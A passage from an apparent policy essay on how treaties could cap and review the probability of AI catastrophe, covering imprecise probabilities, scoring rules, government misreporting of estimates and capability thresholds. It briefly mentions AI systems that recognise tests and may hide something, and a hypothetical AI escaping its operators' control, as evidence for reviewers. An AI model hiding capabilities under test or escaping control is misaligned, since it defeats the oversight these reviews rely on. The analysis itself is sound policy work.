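where β is the price. In the original version, the excess is 1 if warming crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise. With β at 9 in the example above, the middle plan is still best before the research, at an expected total of 5. If the parties learn the sensitivity first, the average total is 3, so the information is worth 2 units. Information can never have a negative value under this rule, because the parties could always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

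If the penalty β for crossing the threshold is low, the parties may give up most of their effort in the case where the danger is greatest. With β at 4, parties who learn that the climate sensitivity is 4 °C face a cost of 6 under the strict plan, but only 1 + 4 = 5 if they choose the lenient plan and cross the threshold. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, found the same sudden drop in effort in a model of the world economy, and corrected it by making the penalty rise with each degree and each year above the threshold.

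They set the price so that, without further learning, the best plan had a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. Learning the climate's response perfectly in 2015 instead of 2075 was worth 0.15 to 0.66% of consumption every year, or up to about a third of the cost of cutting emissions. Until 2050, the recommended policy was close to the one under a fixed limit.

Cost-risk analysis is hard to transfer to AI. A climate target has a temperature and a probability of exceeding it, and the method attaches a penalty to the temperature. An AI limit has only the probability. Suppose the parties applied a penalty for each percentage point above 0.1%. At 0.06% the penalty would be zero, but research would bring a 1% chance of the estimate rising to 5%, which is 4.9 points over the limit. Research would therefore raise the expected penalty, and information would again seem to make the parties worse off. To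 avoid this, they would have to penalize the catastrophe itself, at the same rate for every point of probability from zero up. A precise Bayesian would do the same calculation, and the limit would serve only as a guide to setting the penalty.

The parties give up any firm ceiling. If they think it just worth paying 1 unit to reduce the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, they implicitly price a catastrophe at 1,000 units. If they then learn that the risk is 5%, removing it is worth 50 units. They would accept a halt that cost 40 units, but if it cost 60 they would carry on with a risk fifty times the old limit. Held and Schreyer note that this conflicts with the main reason people want a climate limit, which is that savings elsewhere can't make up for crossing it.

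Choosing the charge β is also a value judgement. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, says that the charge represents preferences when knowledge of the damage is fragmentary, so users of the method have to choose it themselves. States that disagree about how much growth to give up for safety would disagree about β just as they would about the limit.

Better damage estimates could narrow that dispute. *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (University of Hamburg, 2026) describes a version by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that counts known climate damage directly and keeps the price for the rest. Damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health accounted for 58% of the risk implied by a 2 °C target with a 65% chance of being met. An AI version might count losses from cyberattacks directly and use the price for loss of control, which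 has no comparable losses to count.

### When evidence widens the range

The discussion so far has assumed that the government has an exact probability. When a party reports a range instead, new evidence can widen it. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) use the term "dilation" for cases where the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe is 0.06%. They are about to test how well a model recognises that it is in a test, and everyone gives a high score and a low score a 50% chance each. But nobody knows what a high score means. A model that recognises tests might be hiding something, or it might just understand its situation better and follow its instructions more reliably. Let x be the chance of a high score in a world that is heading for catastrophe, which could be anything from 0 to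 1. Then

P(catastrophe | high score) = 0.06% × x / 0.5

P(catastrophe | low score) = 0.06% × (1 − x) / 0.5.

Each of these runs from 0 to 0.12%. If the parties compare the upper probability with the limit, they pass before the test and fail after it, whatever the score. They know this in advance, so a government that wants to comply has a reason to cancel the test. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) observes that this conflicts with a standard result for exact probabilities, that free information is worth having before a final decision.

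Dilation can occur only if the parties can't rule out a connection between the test and the catastrophe. If they knew that the score had no bearing on the danger, x would be 0.5 and the estimate would stay at 0.06%. The range widens because they have a result they can't interpret. They can reduce the widening by agreeing beforehand roughly what the result would mean. If they can establish that x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the range after either score is 0.048 to 0.072%, well within the limit. In this example, establishing that x is between 1/6 and 5/6 is enough to stay within the limit.

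Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) found in *Divisive conditioning* that dilation persists in some models as data accumulate. A review could therefore consider many test results and still end with a wider probability range than it started with, if nobody had worked out how the tests relate to the danger.

### Ranges that never narrow

Belief inertia is the opposite problem, where evidence has no effect on a range. Suppose the parties know nothing about alignment and so allow any probability from 0 to 1 that it is hard. With the risks used above, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.01% to 5%. Researchers then find evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard. Updating divides the odds that alignment is hard by 1,000 for each member of the credal set, but the set still spans 0 to 1.

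| Probability that alignment is hard, before | After |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Every number in the table falls, but the set includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 100%, and some of them are still close to 100% after the evidence. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1, and the upper probability of catastrophe stays at 5%. Excluding exactly 0 and 1 doesn't change this, and neither does stronger evidence, unless it is decisive.

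This is awkward for people who use sets because they want beliefs to reflect only the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that new evidence may be unable to narrow a set wide enough to represent ignorance. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. For instance, if the parties start with a range of 1% to 50%, the same evidence reduces it to between about 0.001% and 0.1%. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in requirements on the whole set as well as on each member.

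Starting with a narrower range works mathematically, but someone has to choose its ends. In this example, the upper probability of catastrophe meets the limit once the highest probability that alignment is hard falls below about 1.8%. If that highest probability starts at 50%, meeting the limit requires evidence favouring easy alignment by about 54 to 1. If it starts at 99%, the evidence must favour easy alignment by about 5,400 to 1. No evidence supports choosing one starting point over the other, yet the choice could determine whether a country complies in five years or fifty.

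Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out that a person's beliefs may depend on whether they think of a new possibility before or after they get the evidence. Two countries that end up with the same list of dangers and the same test results could report different probability ranges because one added a danger to its list after seeing the results.

### Resetting the limit or the estimate

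Reviewers who meet every five years can change the limit, the estimate or both. A country that has exceeded the limit would prefer a higher limit or a lower estimate, so the parties need to decide in advance which kinds of evidence can change the limit and which can change the estimate.

Evidence about how likely a catastrophe is should change the estimate, not the limit. The limit expresses how much risk the parties will accept, so they have reason to reconsider it only if the catastrophe would be worse than they had thought or the cost of avoiding it has changed. For example, the nuclear waste repository is recertified every five years using new inputs, but the release limits stay the same. An unchanged limit can still stop constraining decisions, as COSPAR's did when experts revised the growth values.

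| What the review learns | Estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is harder or easier than expected | Change it | Keep it |
| Someone describes a new route to catastrophe | Recalculate from the start, with all the old evidence | Keep it |
| A test gives a result that the parties can't interpret | Widen the range and record why | Keep it |
| Safety has become much cheaper | Change it only if developers adopt the safeguards | Consider lowering it |
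| No available programme meets the limit | Keep it | Keep it and make the excess as small as possible, at an agreed maximum cost |

The pressure to raise the limit would be greatest in the last row. The Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 climate agreement, provided only for "consideration of strengthening the long-term goal". A rule that allowed only stricter limits would stop a government from raising the limit to avoid acting on bad news, but it would also keep in place a limit that had turned out to be needlessly strict. The parties could instead allow increases that take effect only from the following review, because a government is less likely to know five years ahead whether it would benefit.

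Before each round of research, the parties could record their starting range for the probability of catastrophe, with an upper end well below 100%, and how much each possible result would move it. Because nobody would know the result yet, a government that argued that bad results should raise the estimate only slightly would have to accept that good results would lower it only slightly. A government could still avoid bad news by not doing the research, so the parties could require it and let a country's estimate fall only if the country carried out the tests it had promised.

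Surviving until a review is also evidence, and a government could exploit it. Suppose the limit is 0.1% per decade, and a government plans to take the full 0.1% in the first five years and no risk after that. If no catastrophe has happened by a review at five years, only risk from the remaining years counts toward the limit, so the government can change its plan and take another 0.1%. Each plan met the limit when it was assessed, but the government has run about twice the permitted risk over the decade. If reviews were yearly, it could take 0.1% each year and run a total risk of nearly 1%.

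The parties can remove the gain from postponing restraint by deducting the risk a country has already run, as estimated at the time, from its allowance. This is odd in theory, because the country's options today then depend on the past risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. A separate limit of 0.01% for each year would have much the same effect without requiring a record of past estimates, but a country could not save unused allowance for a year in which it needed more.

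## Whether a commitment stated this way can be checked

Deducting past risk from a country's allowance works only if the country's past estimates were honest and roughly right. Those estimates are hard to check against outcomes, because the most likely outcome over a decade is no catastrophe, even if the most pessimistic of the three assessors is right.

### What quiet years can show

The assessor who puts the probability at 1 in 100,000 gives a quiet decade a probability of 0.99999, and the one who puts it at 1 in 10 gives it 0.9. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the optimist by a factor of only

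0.99999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

Someone who started with equal weights on the three assessors would lower the average estimate from 3.4% to 3.1% after one decade without a catastrophe. Even if the danger stayed constant, it would take about 28 such decades for the evidence to favour the optimist over the pessimist by 20 to 1.

A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, because it is 10,000 times more likely under the pessimist's estimate than under the optimist's. But it would also end the review, and the agreement is meant to prevent catastrophes.

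Smaller events could help show sooner which assessor is closer to the truth. Suppose the pessimist's model gives a 50% chance that some AI system will escape its operators' control for a week during the decade, and the optimist's model gives 1%. An escape would favour the pessimist's model by 50 to 1, and a decade without one would favour the optimist's by about 2 to 1. Reviewers could use this evidence only if the assessors had committed to such forecasts beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also found few questions on which their disagreement would show up so early.

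### Rewards for honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to do at least as well by reporting what they believe as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports r loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected loss is

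p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when r equals p, so the rule is strictly proper.

The formula also shows how much a lie adds to a government's expected loss. Suppose a government believes that its risk is 2 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 1,000 to meet the limit. Its expected loss rises by 0.001², or one in a million. If the treaty charged a billion dollars for each unit of loss, the lie would cost the government an expected $1,000. Under the logarithmic rule, where the loss is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, the lie would cost about $390,000. Both sums are tiny compared with the value of an AI industry, so the parties would need enormous penalties to deter lying.

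They would also have to collect those penalties after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to collect or pay them. Under the Brier rule, a government that expects to pay only if no catastrophe occurs that decade has an expected loss of (1 − p)r², which it minimizes by reporting zero risk, whatever p is.

Scoring is even harder when the forecast determines what the government does. If a government halts AI development because an assessor gave a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe at full speed, it will never learn what would have happened at full speed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm about this problem. Under any proper rule for such decisions, a forecast about an option the government rejected can affect the score only by influencing the government's choice. An assessor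 who wanted a halt could therefore have said 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10 without lowering their score.

### Why ranges are harder to score

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability, if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the forecast. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalise the theorem and use it to argue that Joyce's view that credences are rational because of their closeness to the truth is incompatible with his view that they should be imprecise.

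A rough argument shows why the theorem holds. Each reported range has two possible losses, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If some other report did better in both cases, nobody would choose the honest one, so the pairs of losses must lie along a single curve on which one loss rises as the other falls. Since it takes two numbers to describe a range but only one to describe a position on a curve, a continuous rule has to give the same pair of losses to some different ranges. A forecaster whose honest range is one of these has no reason to report it rather than another range with the same losses.

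Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result without requiring continuity. They count a scoring rule as proper only if the honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's credal set. A forecaster who knows nothing would honestly report "0 to 1". That set includes certainty in both directions, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report whatever happens. A forecaster who is sure that the probability is exactly 1 in 10 could therefore also report "0 to 1" without losing anything. For the honest report to do at least as well for this forecaster too, the two reports must get the same score. The same reasoning applies to other reports, so the only proper rules give every report the same score and therefore offer no reward for honesty.

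Both results assume that the forecaster relies only on the set of probabilities, which often doesn't determine which of two reports is better. Later work makes more progress by adding an assumption about how people choose between such reports.

### What later work assumes

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by the loss from the action that someone using it would choose under the maxmin rule. They assume the data come from many independent draws whose probabilities vary within a set, and they measure the forecaster's performance by the worst average loss over that set. Under these assumptions, reporting the true set does at least as well as any other constant report.

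A forecaster who honestly reports a set of probabilities may still score no better, because for any given way of counting losses, there are sets for which some single probability scores just as well. But for every report that differs from the forecaster's true set, the true set scores better under at least one way of counting losses. Ranges are therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecast. This describes a treaty quite well, since governments that read the same report may value growth and safety differently.

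Fröhlich and Williamson also find that a forecast can score well even when its range is not trustworthy. They treat a forecaster as an insurer who covers the losses that follow from the forecast, and ask whether the implied premium would cover those losses in the long run. In some cases the forecast that leads to the best actions implies too small a premium. A report designed to help a government choose well could therefore understate the danger that its neighbours want to know about. The test also depends on long-run results, which an AI treaty can't supply because it covers one catastrophe over a few decades.

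In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker tells the forecaster how it will turn a range of probabilities into a decision, such as by averaging or using the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of whatever the decision-maker gains. This makes honesty at least as good as lying. But honesty can't be strictly better for every range if the decision-maker's method always ranks one option above another when it is better under every probability in the range. For example, if the decision-maker announces that it will use the midpoint, a forecaster can report the midpoint alone and get the same reward.

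Their solution is to keep the method secret until the report is in and then draw it at random from a known distribution. Suppose the reviewers will put a weight λ on the upper end of the range and 1 − λ on the lower end, with λ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and will apply the Brier rule to the resulting number. If a forecaster misstates the lower end by x and the upper end by y, the expected extra loss is

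(x² + xy + y²) / 3,

which is zero only if both ends are honest. This gets round the impossibility results because the forecaster no longer faces a fixed rule.

The calculation assumes that forecasters judge their own prospects with the same randomly drawn weights. A government that privately relies on the midpoint of its range would do best to report that midpoint as both ends, so reviewers would see an exact number even though the range was wide. The method also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the reward, but a government cares about whether it passes. If the drawn weight also determined compliance, a country with the three assessors' range would pass only when λ was below about 0.01, which would happen about 1 time in 100. Few governments would let a random draw decide whether their AI companies may continue.

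Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which single forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would be willing to make under ordinary scoring rules. The answer depends on the person's decision rule. Under Levi's E-admissibility, the person is willing to report any probability in the set and no others, so a full list of acceptable reports would reveal the set. But the scoring rule scores only one report and gives the forecaster no reason to disclose the list.

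Under maxmin, the forecaster is willing to report only one number. If the range lies below one half, that number is the upper end under the Brier rule. A government that sincerely followed maxmin and cared only about its score would therefore report the upper probability unprompted. If the range includes one half, the government would report one half, whatever the ends are.

Bets are less reliable than scores as evidence of what someone believes. Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who must offer prices to a gambler who already knows the answer. If the bookmaker can set separate prices for buying and selling, the safe course is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which reveals nothing about the bookmaker's beliefs. A government that had to back its estimate with bets against a better-informed rival would have the same reason to offer the range from 0 to 1.

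*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a series of probability ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a government gives each of 200 possible incidents a probability between 1% and 5%, it passes if between 2 and 10 of them happen. This test has a similar gap, because someone who always answers "0 to 1" always passes. It becomes more useful when combined with a limit on the upper probability, because "0 to 1" exceeds the limit and upper probabilities that are too low fail the test. The combination could check forecasts of common incidents, but not a forecast of one catastrophe.

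### How a government would shade its report

A government that wants its developers to carry on gains more from a favourable verdict than from a good score. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which has the same title as the OECD summary, lists the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. The easiest way to lower an estimate depends on the compliance rule.

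Under a mean rule, a government can meet the limit by claiming to be more certain than it is, without changing its central estimate. Suppose its honest distribution is lognormal, with a median of 0.2 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.5 in 1,000. The mean is about 2.2 in 1,000, more than twice the limit. If the government instead reports a 95th percentile of 3.8 in 1,000 with the same median, the mean falls to the limit. Reviewers would have to show that the government's experts were twice as uncertain as they claimed about the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence.

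An upper-bound rule makes most of the distribution irrelevant, so the government needs to dispute only the model that gives the highest probability. It could say, for example, that the model's assumptions are no longer credible. That is a specific claim, though, and reviewers can ask what evidence supports it.

Under a rule-out standard, a government gains nothing by being vague, but it has a reason to report only favourable evidence. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time, and a government has a dangerous model tested ten times. If the tests are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one misses the ability, and the government could submit only that result. If it had to publish all ten, the chance that every test missed the ability would be 1 in 10 billion. Tests of the same model tend to miss the same things, so the real protection is weaker, but a duty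 to register each test before running it would still remove the easiest form of cheating.

At a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues, 22 experts mentioned gaming, under-reporting and AI systems that recognise a test. They also noted that no standard template exists for reporting test results in a comparable form. A country can also decline to report at all, as the Soviet Union did for years about how it sterilised its spacecraft.

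A government can use any of these tricks without making a false claim that reviewers could later disprove. A treaty therefore has to rely on inspecting how governments reached their estimates, much as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it made the operators of the waste repository redo their calculations. Inspectors can check whether a country used the agreed model, included every expert and ran every test, but not whether it believes the answer.

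### A probability limit behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest using a probability limit without making compliance depend on a probability estimate. Regulators or companies state how much risk they will accept and use this to decide which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Developers then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. The amount of computing power used in training serves only as an early filter for models that need a closer look.

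To derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, analysts model the steps that lead from an AI system to harm. They look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring it back below. Reaching that level of capability then triggers the safeguards. As a precedent, Koessler and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator, which uses risk thresholds to determine what safety measures are adequate.

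Suppose the parties expect 100 groups to attempt a catastrophic attack over a decade, each with a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and it stays within the limit of 1 in 1,000 as long as AI raises each group's chances no more than tenfold. If experts judge that a model scoring 60 on some test would raise those chances tenfold, the parties can require strict safeguards for every model that scores 60 or more. Reviewers would then check scores and safeguards, and nobody would have to report a probability of catastrophe.

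Koessler and colleagues argue that a top-level risk limit could align companies' conduct with what society will accept, help them spend safety resources consistently, and make it harder to learn the level of risk first and then decide it is acceptable. But they think the limit should inform capability thresholds without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. If the estimates improved, the limit could play a more direct part.

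The weak point is the link between the layers. If a score of 60 raises the attackers' chances a hundredfold, the risk is about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Every developer may still be keeping its pledge, and every review would report full compliance. The mistake would probably go unnoticed, because there would still be a 99% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. A shared threshold makes this worse in one respect, because the same error would affect every country at once.

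A margin gives some protection. If there is a 10% chance that the experts have underestimated the effect by a factor of ten, the average risk at their threshold is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019,

nearly twice the limit. Setting the threshold at the score that they associate with a fivefold increase would bring the average back within the limit. But someone has to supply the figure of 10%, and governments that disagree about the danger will probably disagree about that too.

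Under the two-layer design, the parties still argue about probabilities, but only while they are setting the threshold, not every time a developer wants to release something. A government whose best AI model scores 65 has an obvious interest in arguing for a risk model that puts the threshold at 70. If the parties settle the threshold before anyone has trained a model near it, each government is less sure which number will suit it. They would also have to review the link between test scores and risk on a fixed timetable, because attackers learn and defences change even when the test stays the same.

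### Bayesian networks and the missing link

Current rules mostly leave this link vague. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The bill specifies how severe the event must be, but its only standard for likelihood is the word "plausibly". The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what qualifies.

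Company thresholds have the same weakness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected those for cyberattacks and found that many rely solely on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm. Several depend on whether a model gives attackers "meaningful", "material" or "sufficient" help. The company Magic was more specific, and one of its conditions was that a model cut a malicious expert's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold.

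Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose building the link with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Analysts can change one probability when new evidence arrives and recalculate the rest. In their case study of phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, they break the threat into measurable variables and recombine them into an estimate of the risk.

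In a small invented network, there is a 30% chance that a model can write messages that fool careful readers, and email filters stop 70% of such messages. An attack succeeds 20% of the time if the model has this ability and the filters fail, and 2% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of success is 3.6%. If a test raises the probability that the model has the ability to 80%, the chance of success rises to 6.3%. If better filters then stop 90% of the messages, the chance of success falls to 3.4%, lower than at the start, even though the model is probably more capable. A threshold based only on the test would not account for the effect of the filters.

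Reviewers could dispute a single entry in such a network instead of the final estimate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people know when they are approaching one. Such a threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The proposal is therefore a plausible way to connect Koessler and colleagues' layers, at least for harms that resemble attacks people already study.

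The method has limits that matter more for a treaty than for a company. A variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Workshop participants did not agree on which kind of model suits which AI risk, and Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing results from different structures is itself a problem. Two governments with different networks could therefore repeat the three assessors' dispute in more detail. The parties could agree on one network, but they would have hardly any measurements to put in it for loss of control.

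### Six pledges and the five-part test

The table applies the five-part test for a reviewable commitment to six pledges that a government might make.

| Pledge | Defined quantity | Method fixed first | Reviewers agree | Breach found in time | Changed assumptions don't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mean estimate below the limit | Yes | If the panel, weights and model are fixed | Only if they use one model | Yes | No |
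| Keep the upper bound below the limit | Yes | If the rule for admitting models is fixed | Only if they agree which models count | Yes | Only if evidence alone can remove a model |
| Ban training above a computing limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the computers | If inspectors learn of a run early | Yes |
| Treat a danger as present until tests exclude it | Yes | If the tests and pass marks are fixed | Mostly | Yes | Only if every result counts |
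| Follow an adaptive plan with triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the triggers are measurable | If the triggers come early enough | Yes, unless a party can move its triggers |
| Follow an agreed assessment procedure | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Pledges about a mean or an upper bound come closest to what the parties want, but they are the hardest to check. The parties could make both easier to check by agreeing on a single model, panel and set of weights, so that every reviewer would calculate the same answer. But they would then be limiting the output of that model, as COSPAR did with the formula for Mars, and the actual risk could be much higher. The parties must also let estimates change with new evidence, and each change is an opportunity to choose convenient assumptions. An upper bound is somewhat harder to manipulate this way than a mean, because a government has to give a reason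 for discarding a particular model, whereas it can lower a mean by adjusting weights that nobody could justify to begin with.

The ban is relatively easy to check because it concerns something inspectors can measure, but this depends on its wording. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, reviewers could agree on the number of operations in a training run, but they might argue for years about what counts as a material advance towards superintelligence. A government can keep the computing pledge without estimating any probability, but the danger may still grow as algorithms improve.

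A rule-out duty is more closely tied to danger than a computing limit is. But when OpenAI applied such a standard to Astra, it chose the tests and judged the results itself. Other states would want testers they trusted, access to the model with its safeguards off, and a pass mark fixed before the results were known. They would also have to accept that a model might pass because the tests were poor.

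An adaptive plan shares this weakness, since its triggers are only as reliable as the signals they use. Reviewers can easily check whether a model has passed a certain score, but not whether the response will come in time. They could therefore keep judging a plan sound until it is too late to respond.

The procedural pledge is the easiest to check. It might oblige each government to register tests before running them, publish every result by a set date, include every estimate from a fixed panel along with the reasons for it, and let foreign experts repeat part of the work. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that could serve as a basis. Assessors use a structured list of AI capabilities and other system features to look for hazards, trace how each one could lead to harm, place the risk in a band, and record their assumptions. Reviewers might still disagree about whether a country had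 done some step well enough, but they could tell whether it had left out a panel member or withheld a result.

A country could do all this, find that its panel put the risk at 1 in 10, and carry on without breaking its commitment. To prevent this, the procedure must oblige the country to act. Suppose the parties agree that if any of the three assessors puts the risk above 1 in 1,000, the country must treat its most capable models as dangerous until the listed tests rule out the abilities that worry that assessor. The most pessimistic assessor's estimate of 1 in 10 would then trigger this duty, even if the government disagreed. Reviewers would check that all three estimates were published, that every registered test had a published result, and that the safeguards stayed in place until the models passed. They could do this without deciding which estimate was right.

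A government that dropped the pessimist from its panel would break this pledge, whatever reason it gave. It could still press the pessimist to report a lower number, so the parties would need to protect assessors from the governments they assess, perhaps by letting other states appoint some of the assessors. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the country could lift its safeguards without breaking its pledge, even though the true risk was far above the limit.
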